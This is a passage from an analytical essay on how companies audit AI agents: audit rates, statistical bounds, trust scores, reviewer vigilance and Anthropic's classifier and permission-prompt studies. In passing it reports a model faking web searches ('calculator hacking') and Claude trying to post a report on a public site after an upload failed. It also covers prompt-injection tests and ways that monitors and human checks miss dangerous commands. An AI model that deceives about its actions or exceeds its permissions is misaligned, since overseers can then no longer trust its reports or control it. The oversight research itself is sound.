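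Neyman allocation can push an audit rate to zero by itself, because the company has to estimate m from past checks. If none of them found an error in domestic refunds, the estimate is 0%, the standard deviation is zero and so is the new audit rate. The company would then never find out if domestic refunds started to go wrong. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) both prevent this with a minimum audit probability. Such an audit floor can also help keep the whole oversight system stable.

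The savings vary. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, Gao and colleagues' method needed about 870 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, plain random checking had a variance only 7.7% above that of the ideal allocation. Their own scheme has to learn which cases are uncertain. With 20,000 agent runs to learn from, it did no better than random checking, but with 500,000 its variance was within 1.8% of the ideal. A company whose agent does one kind of work, or not very much of it, may therefore gain little from a more complex scheme.

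Neyman allocation also treats all errors alike. A wrong refund of $20,000 counts the same as one of $20, so large refunds get few checks if errors in them are rare. A company that cares mainly about losses could use the standard deviation of the money lost instead, but it would have to estimate that from very few large errors.

Both papers combine human checks with an AI judge, a second model that assesses every case. A company can't measure the judge's accuracy once and keep relying on that figure. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of an agent's successes in the shortest third of its runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. In their own simulation, which was partly based on synthetic data, correcting every agent's score with the same accuracy figures left biases of up to 24.5 percentage points in the estimated success rates.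 Checking a random sample by hand reduced the largest bias to less than 0.3 points.

An auditor who wants to find faults, and doesn't need to know how common they are, can test the cases she finds most suspicious and choose each one based on the last. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) develops tests for this kind of search that sometimes reach a firm conclusion after only 20 cases. But because the auditor seeks out difficult cases, her results can't be used to estimate the average error rate. Passing such an audit also proves little if the auditor was bad at finding faults. A rule that relaxes oversight after a clean audit should therefore take account of who did the audit and how.

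### Looking at the results as they come in

A company that adjusts its audit rate as it goes will look at the results many times. The usual 95% confidence interval is designed for one look, at a sample size fixed in advance. If a manager recalculates it after every check and cuts the audits as soon as it looks good enough, she is more likely to be misled by chance. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 series of agent runs and recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true success rate every time in only 53.5% of the series.

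"Anytime-valid" methods, which are based on betting, solve this problem. Suppose someone claims that an agent causes incidents in 1% of its actions, and a gambler with $1 bets against that claim. Before each check, she stakes 2% of her money on an incident. If there is one, she gets back 100 times her stake, and otherwise she loses it. The bet is fair if the rate is 1%. Each incident multiplies her money by 2.98, and each clean check by 0.98.

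If the bets are fair, the chance that her money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. After 5 incidents in 100 checks, she has about $34, which is good evidence that the true rate isn't 1%. Betting against every possible rate, both that the true rate is higher and that it is lower, leaves a range of rates that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Ameur and colleagues calculated ranges this way, and in 99.5% of their series the range contained the true success rate at every look. By the end, though, it was wider on average than the usual interval, so a company needs more checks to reach the same precision.

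With an anytime-valid method, the company can change the audit rate, even in response to earlier results, as long as it sets the rate before it sees the outcome of the next check. A cut in audits only slows the collection of evidence, which avoids the spiral in the earlier refund example, where each cut led to another.

The guarantee holds only if the company chooses which actions to check at random, with a known probability that never falls below a fixed minimum above zero. A lower minimum can slow the company's learning. If an action had a 1% chance of being checked, an error found in it counts as 100 errors, so the gambler must keep her stakes small enough to survive a surprise of that size. The checks must also be accurate. If reviewers recognise only half of the incidents, the method gives a valid range for half the true rate.

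The agent's chance of success must also stay the same throughout. Ameur and colleagues explain that this holds for one unchanging agent on independently drawn tasks, but not if the agent receives updates, the tasks come in related clusters or the results mix several agents. Suppose a company checks 10,000 actions by one version of an agent and finds 10 incidents, then checks 200 by the next version and finds 10 more. The combined rate is 0.2%, but the new version's rate is 5%.

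Starting a new record after each update solves this, but it leaves little evidence for a while. The record might never get very long for agents that change often, such as the network agents Malik describes, which can revise their own procedures. This is the same weakness that Lieberman examined in Dodge's plan, since both guarantees depend on a constant rate. Randomly timed checks can help a company notice that an agent has changed, though they can't prevent the change.

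### How small an audit rate can be

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines how small an audit rate can be in a related setting. A company can test a change to an AI product on a stored set of tasks, then run an A/B test, which gives the change to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. To save time, it might skip the A/B test for changes that score very well on the stored tasks. But if high scores stop leading to real improvements, the company may not notice, because it is running A/B tests only on changes with middling scores.

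Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of the high-scoring changes through an A/B test anyway. Any share above zero keeps these audits representative, so he concludes that the audit rate mainly affects how quickly problems are found. In his simulation, the changes with the largest real gains on the stored tasks start to help users less at a certain point, and some begin to harm them. Without audits, the company then releases about six harmful changes per period, and watching the remaining A/B tests reveals the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Auditing 40% of the high-scoring changes reveals it in 96% of runs, after a median of 3.5 periods.

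An audit rate of 40% is not small, and fast detection matters a great deal when harm continues until someone notices. The simulated company releases about 19 changes per period, so it took roughly 27 audits to find the problem. At a rate of 4%, 27 audits would take about 35 periods, and by then the company would have released around 200 harmful changes. This is a rough estimate, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate as an open question, but it suggests that the number of audits matters more than the percentage.

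Dodge's formula gives the chance that an inspector finds no defect among the next N items as (1 − fp)ᴺ, where p is the share of items that are defective and f is the fraction she samples. Suppose the refund agent has been free of incidents and suddenly starts causing them in 1% of its actions. At 10,000 actions a week, checking 3% of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one incident within a week. A smaller company whose agent takes 500 actions a week would have to check 60% of them for the same chance. If the smaller company's reviewers recognised only half of the incidents, even checking every action would give only a 92% chance.

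## What a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 of the refund agent's actions at random and find no incidents. That clean record rules out high incident rates, but it doesn't show whether the agent never causes incidents or causes one in every 20,000 actions and none happened to be in the sample.

### The rule of three

If an agent causes incidents in a share p of its actions, and reviewers recognise every incident they see, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one where:

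(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np is about 3, which gives the "rule of three":

95% upper bound on the incident rate ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean checks, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows up to 30 incidents a month for an agent that takes 100,000 actions a month. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to a standard set of 520 harmful requests, its true rate on such requests could be as high as 0.57%.

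Reviewers also miss some incidents. If they detect an incident with probability d, each check finds one with probability d × p, and the bound becomes 3/(n × d). The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped about 14% of dangerous commands. At that detection rate, 10,000 clean checks give a bound of about 0.2%, about seven times the bound for perfect reviewers. A company that has never measured its detection probability can't calculate this bound, and if it uses 3/n instead, it assumes that its reviewers miss nothing.

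The checks must also be independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) analyses 456 runs of an agent on 114 tasks, in which the agent never broke one particular rule. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the violation rate. But runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, and counting each task once raises the bound to 2.6%. Even the higher bound covers only the rule as written. The agent also never broke a rule requiring it to check its fuel usage before refuelling, but in one run it checked and then refuelled contrary to its own reading.

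The 5% in these calculations is the chance that a bad agent would have a clean record. The chance that an agent with a clean record is bad also depends on how likely the company thought it was to be bad beforehand.

### Trust scores

Many schemes for managing agents build that earlier belief into a Bayesian trust score. The simplest version starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the updated belief is a Beta distribution with mean (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). An agent with 200 successes and no failures therefore scores 201/202, or 99.5%.

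That looks like an agent that fails once in 200 actions, but the average doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The probability that the failure rate is above x is (1 − x)²⁰¹, which falls to 5% only when x reaches about 1.5%. So a failure rate three times the estimate is still credible.

Another option is the Wilson lower bound, a cautious success-rate estimate that is lower for shorter records. For a perfect record of n actions, it equals n/(n + 3.84). *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this bound for high-stakes decisions. The table compares the two options for perfect records.

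| Clean actions | Average score, uniform prior | Failure rate still credible | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.7% | 24% | 72.2% |
| 50 | 98.1% | 5.7% | 92.9% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 1.5% | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

A promotion threshold based on an average score can be easy to reach. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a system that controls which information agents may use, scores an agent on its last 100 operations and promotes it if the average exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. With a uniform prior and equal weights, 49 clean operations would be enough for promotion, although a failure rate of 5.8% would still be credible. SAFEFLOW weights riskier operations differently, so the number it requires will differ. But because it looks at only 100 operations, even years of clean operations couldn't bring the highest credible failure rate much below 3%.

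*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) gradually reduces the weight of old results and gives failures extra weight. If each failure counts three times, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time ends up with a score of only 0.75. The extra weight has no effect on a clean record, which contains no failures. Reducing the weight of old results can even make a clean record look too good. If each new action reduces the weight of earlier results by 1%, the score after 500 clean actions is above 99.99%, because the doubt in the starting belief has faded too. Yet the score rests on only about 100 actions' worth of evidence.

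### How cutting audits produces clean months

Suppose the refund agent takes 100,000 actions a month and causes an incident in 1 of every 10,000, so there are about 10 incidents a month. Reviewers recognise half of the incidents they see. If they check 10% of the actions, they record an average of 0.5 incidents a month, and the chance of recording none is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If they check 1%, the average falls to 0.05 and the chance of recording none rises to 95%.

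| Audit rate | Chance of a clean month | Chance of six clean months in a row | Monthly incidents that one clean month can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7% | almost zero | up to 6 |
| 10% | 61% | 5% | up to 60 |
| 1% | 95% | 74% | up to 600 |

A manager who cuts the audit rate from 10% to 1% will therefore probably see many more clean months from the same agent. But each clean month provides only a tenth as much evidence as before, according to the corrected rule of three (last column).

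The agent could also get ten times worse without her noticing. It would then cause about 100 incidents a month, and at an audit rate of 1% the chance of a clean month would be 61%, the same as before the cut.

### Rare and expensive incidents

Tail risk can make expected losses high even when incidents are very rare. Suppose a clerk's approval costs 50 cents per refund, so dropping it would save $500,000 per million refunds. Suppose also that one request in a million is a sophisticated fraud that gets the agent to send criminals $5 million, and that a clerk would stop half of these. Without approval, the company would lose an extra $2.5 million per million refunds on average, five times what it saves.

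The savings start immediately, but a fraud may take years to appear. At 100,000 refunds a month, about 90% of months would pass without a fraud, and the company would be $50,000 better off in each of them. Someone would notice a missing $5 million without an audit, so every refund counts as checked, but ruling out a rate of one in a million still takes 3 million clean refunds, or 30 months. A leak of customer data might go unnoticed unless a reviewer looked for it. If reviewers checked 10% of actions and recognised half of the leaks, ruling out the same rate would take 50 years.

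Smaller incidents may not help the company estimate these risks, because the two can have different causes. For example, an agent that never miscalculates a refund may still accept a well-made forgery.

### When the past record stops applying

All of these calculations assume that the agent and its work stay the same. The most obvious thing that could change them is a model update. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well OpenAI could predict misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT. One method assumed that the old rates would continue. The other, a simulation, had the new model answer a sample of old conversations and measured how often it misbehaved. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The old rate was the better forecast for most of the 9 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of less than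 1.5, and the simulation was better for 8 of the 11 that changed more.

A company doesn't know in advance which kinds of misbehavior will change in frequency, and a new model may also misbehave in a way no earlier model did. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Rates can also change without a new model. The typical variation while a model was in use was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during that time.

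New tasks cause a similar problem, and so can rewording an old request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that it would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million tries. They then tried 25 rewordings with the same meaning, and the worst one got a harmful answer 28% of the time.

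Some schemes therefore don't carry trust over to new work. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution*, an agent with an excellent record in coding starts from a neutral score of 0.5 on its first medical task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, argue for giving the old record partial credit. In their example, a self-driving car has driven through winter without a failure, and assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Using the most pessimistic prior that fits the assessors' beliefs, they find that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Each additional winter scenario counts for less, because winter driving can't remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe.

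This is a favourable example because the car is unchanged and summer is probably easier. Promotion usually gives an agent harder work, so a company that counted 1,000 small refunds as 120 large ones might still be giving the agent too much credit.

Wider permissions can also weaken the assurance that old test results give, even if the agent becomes no more skilled. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. If every failure sends the agent back to the first step, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at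 any step in real use than in the tests. Permission to save files between sessions could let an agent keep progress that it would otherwise lose.

Companies often run many copies of one model, and the copies tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents using the same model in simulated prediction markets had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The estimate for ten agents using different models was still only 2.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) links such shared errors to models having the same developer or a similar architecture or size.

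If ten copies of a refund agent each handle the same 1,000 test cases without a mistake, the result is much weaker evidence than 10,000 clean checks on different cases. If the copies handle different refunds chosen at random, every check helps estimate the average error rate. But that average doesn't show that the copies could all fail at once, for example if someone adds a badly worded paragraph to the refund policy.

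### Forecasting failures before they happen

Researchers have tried to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a language model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that gets a safe answer today might get a harmful one in 1 of every 10,000 tries. They call this its elicitation probability, and their method works as follows:

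1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each of, say, 1,000 test requests.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of their rarity. The highest score is a 1-in-1,000 result, the second highest a 1-in-500 result, and so on. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the points will lie close to a straight line.
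4. Extend the line to predict the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 requests.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried for that kind of misuse, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a clean test result alone provides no forecast of the worst case. The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is much easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer.

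Angell and colleagues removed the need for that shortcut. They altered a model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then gave each harmful answer less weight to correct for the alteration. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries.

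*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on two small models. In one set of tests, on events rarer than one in 10 million, its method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not alter the model, but repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

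These methods can also miss the events they search for. Yang and colleagues tried a rival method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), and it found no examples of events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, so an estimate of zero from such a search has the same limits as a clean record. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best estimator depends on which errors matter more. In their tests on very small models, a method that tended to overestimate rare probabilities did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. A company deciding whether to stop checking payments would probably want that bias towards overestimating.

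So far, researchers have tested these methods mostly on single answers, while an agent may take hundreds of actions in one task. Someone also has to specify the failure in advance, so the methods won't find a latent fault that nobody has thought of. They could still be useful when incidents are rare. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, since it can rise before the first incident.

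### When some evidence is enough

A manager could reply that even weak evidence is better than none, and that companies can't wait decades for proof. Kaur makes a version of this argument against people who dismiss safety tests as nearly worthless. If one model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of prompts and another to 1%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a harmful answer. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, and at 0.005% and 0.01% a clean result barely helps tell the models apart.

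The reply therefore works when a bad agent would probably have been caught by now. By the rule of three, a clean record is good evidence against a given incident rate if reviewers would have expected to record at least three incidents at that rate. A few weeks of checks may be enough for common, minor mistakes.

Better checks can also make a short record more informative. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, skilled testers get harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by these testers is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test prompts, if safe models give harmful answers to 0.05% of those prompts and unsafe models to 0.1%. To know their success rate, though, the testers have to try their methods on a model they already know is unsafe.

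The reply is also stronger when the next step is small. With a uniform prior and perfect checks, the chance that the next m actions will all be incident-free after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean checks, this is 99% for the next 100 actions, 50% for the next 10,000 and 9% for the next 100,000. These figures depend on the prior, so *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst case over a set of priors.

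*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that Airbus A320-series aircraft had made over 62 million flights, while there might be only a thousand test flights before certification. Those tests can't show that the software will work for the aircraft's whole lifetime. But they may justify flying a few aircraft for six months, when combined with evidence about how engineers built the software. Those flights then help justify flying a larger fleet for the next six months. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar staged approach for self-driving cars.

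Relying on a clean record works in aviation partly because people notice serious failures even without a scheduled inspection. An agent's mistakes may go unseen unless someone checks for them. If a company gives an agent ten times as much work and cuts the audit rate to a tenth, reviewers make the same number of checks, so the evidence grows no faster while ten times as many actions depend on it.

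## Why people notice less when incidents are rare

People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it turns up less often. An agent that improves will therefore probably look even better in the log than it is. The formula for a clean record leaves out this effect because it uses a fixed detection probability. If a reviewer catches half of the incidents this month, the formula uses one half for next month too, even if incidents have become rarer.

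### The prevalence effect

People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

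*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that researchers have found that even trained radiologists and airport security officers miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, expert mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. A clinic differs from a test in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But a company that tests its reviewers on a special batch full of faults could overestimate their detection probability in ordinary work, as a hospital could if it relied on the 12% figure.

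Detection can fall much further when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Suppose the refund agent's true incident rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, and its reviewers performed like these players. The true rate would have fallen twentyfold, but the rate in the log would fall nearly seventyfold, from 1.84% to 0.027%. The real numbers would differ, because reading refund requests isn't much like scanning suitcases.

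The players' success also depended on how often each kind of item appeared. So a reviewer who finds many miscalculated refunds may still miss a sophisticated fraud because she rarely sees one.

Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses by people who had seen the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, repeatedly asked 60 people during a search whether they were thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, wandering attention accounted for most of the effect. An undo button would help someone who clicks "approve" too fast and realises it at once, provided the agent hasn't yet done anything irreversible, but it wouldn't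 help someone who missed the problem because their mind had wandered.

The effect is also hard to get rid of. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review attempts that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Their own method was to plant extra targets and tell people afterwards where the targets had been. This reduced misses, but mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones.

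Not every experiment finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices missed rare targets no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. If so, reviewers may still catch obvious mistakes, such as a $20,000 refund for a $20 purchase, but miss subtle ones and so leave them out of the log.

### Automation complacency

People miss a machine's mistakes partly because the mistakes are rare, and partly because they learn to trust the machine and give their attention to something else. Psychologists call the second cause automation complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and can't be overcome with simple practice.

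In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers did two flight tasks by hand in a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines and occasionally failed. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system had a constant failure rate were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods. Volunteers noticed failures very well when watching the engines was their only task. Most companies would want an agent with a steady record, but that steadiness may also make its reviewers less vigilant.

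Anyone who uses an agent for their own work has a competing task. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such users have to pursue their own goal while also approving actions, checking accuracy and anticipating harm. Agents also produce too much to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that reading all of their agents' output would take even the company's non-technical staff half of their work week. In response, employees have built tools to monitor the agents, so they increasingly look at a summary of the work instead of the work itself.

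### The test with 1,053 people

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed.

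The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same.

Rarity could explain the decline, since a tester who has approved fifty harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. But so could tiredness, and the two are hard to tell apart when each person sees only one dangerous command. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach fifty prompts.

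Anthropic ran the study itself and used it to justify making the classifier the default. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and a developer who might delete her company's customer database would probably read more carefully. But even if she caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, she would miss more than half of them. Anthropic's article also omits the classifier's false alarm rate, which is a bigger gap in the comparison because a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

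Data from real use shows a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may use it for different kinds of work.

### Approval as a habit

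In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. If both figures cover similar users, the share of prompts that people rejected fell by more than half in five months.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones still approves 99.9% of commands. But the testers add evidence that people who approve nearly everything may also approve the dangerous command.

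Standing permissions are a clearer sign of relaxed oversight, because they remove the prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules are very broad. Some allow any shell command, and far more allow any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python. A user who writes such a rule to run one harmless script has also approved every other script in that language, including ones the agent hasn't written yet. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off.

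Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, but they take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A permission that someone granted in a hurry months ago can therefore come back without anyone approving it again.

The rise in full automatic approval over a user's first 750 sessions looks like the same habit forming. But Anthropic's data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out the following February. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred to give the AI more autonomy from the start, so the rise probably overstates how much an ordinary user's behaviour changes.

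### What makes people stop checking

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it properly. They checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake and when the AI had done well before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave similar reasons.

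Some of the 12 interviewees had decided to stop checking and could explain why. Others, such as the person whose AI cited an article that didn't exist, didn't notice they had stopped until something went wrong. Interviews can't show how often people miss a mistake and never find out, so Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment.

In the experiment, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a fault that the automatic checks caught. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, which the checks missed. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

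The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond what the task required, so laziness doesn't explain the failures. Often the extra checks couldn't have exposed the defect, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. If a manager had asked these reviewers whether they had checked the work, they would have sincerely said yes, and the answer would have been misleading.

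Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and across the whole experiment people did no better after a visible failure than before one, so the researchers call the result suggestive. If the result holds up, a company that tightens its audits for a month after an incident may get careful checks for only the first day.

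Telling people what they had missed may help more. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though practice may explain some of the increase.

The agent in this experiment made a mistake in two thirds of its tasks, a rate few companies would tolerate. If people miss most silent defects when they have so many reasons to be suspicious, they will probably miss a larger share with an agent that is nearly always right.

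### What experienced users do instead

Reading fewer commands is reasonable if people use the time for better checks. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do. Users in general reject its plans far more often than its permission requests. A plan may cover dozens of commands, so reading one plan closely could do more good than glancing at every command in it.

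Reviewing an agent's plan is probably the best use of a busy person's attention, but a plan doesn't include what the agent improvises when something goes wrong. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt, but a person who had approved a plan to upload the report to the internal drive would have had no warning. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

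People reject some plans because they spot a danger and others because they would prefer a different design. Similarly, many interruptions only add missing context.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested more directly whether experience with agents makes people better at finding faults, and found no sign that it does. Skill at the underlying work did seem to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. An experienced user of agents who knows little about databases may therefore steer the agent well and still approve a command that deletes the wrong table.

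### Who checks the checker

An automatic checker doesn't get bored, and Anthropic's figures make it hard to argue for going back to people clicking through prompts. But the checker also misses some dangerous commands, and someone has to find those. The 1,053-person study gives an idea of how well people would do.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
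| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped about 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed (6 of 116), compared with about 15% of the ones it blocked. So the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too, and adding a tester's judgment to the classifier's would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

The auditor's job is also harder than the testers' was, because the classifier makes dangerous commands rarer. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If the classifier stops 89% of those, only about one in 9,000 of the commands it allows is dangerous. The prevalence effect suggests that a person reviewing the allowed commands will miss a larger share of the dangerous ones as the classifier improves.

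An auditor may also be influenced by the classifier's verdict if she sees it first. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts work with an AI agent that favoured one of two defensible options, chosen at random, on each of several decisions. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option it favoured 86% of the time. When they explained their choices afterwards, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Neither option was wrong, so the study doesn't measure missed errors, but it suggests that an auditor's agreement with a machine is weak evidence that the machine was right. Her written reasons might not reveal the machine's influence.

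When real incidents are rare, auditors can still test oversight by planting faults, because they know how many there are to find. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to test auto mode's classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Some of the attacks came from a set that Anthropic never saw, which makes the improvement more convincing. But Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

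A test in which no attack succeeds can reveal as little about a checker as about an agent. In another outside test, 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions all failed against three Claude models in auto mode. But such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode or any other added safeguard. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average. The test is therefore strong evidence of the models' own resistance, but it provides very little information about what auto mode adds.

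Writing the rules in advance doesn't remove the need for attention either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves stopped less overreach than either approving actions one by one or letting a model decide. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

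Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible while the classifier misses one dangerous command in nine, but people will be making the most serious decisions after losing the habit of making smaller ones. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data to verify its safety practices. These evaluators would have no deadline that depends on the agent's work, but the problems they look for would be just as rare.

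### Near misses and changing standards

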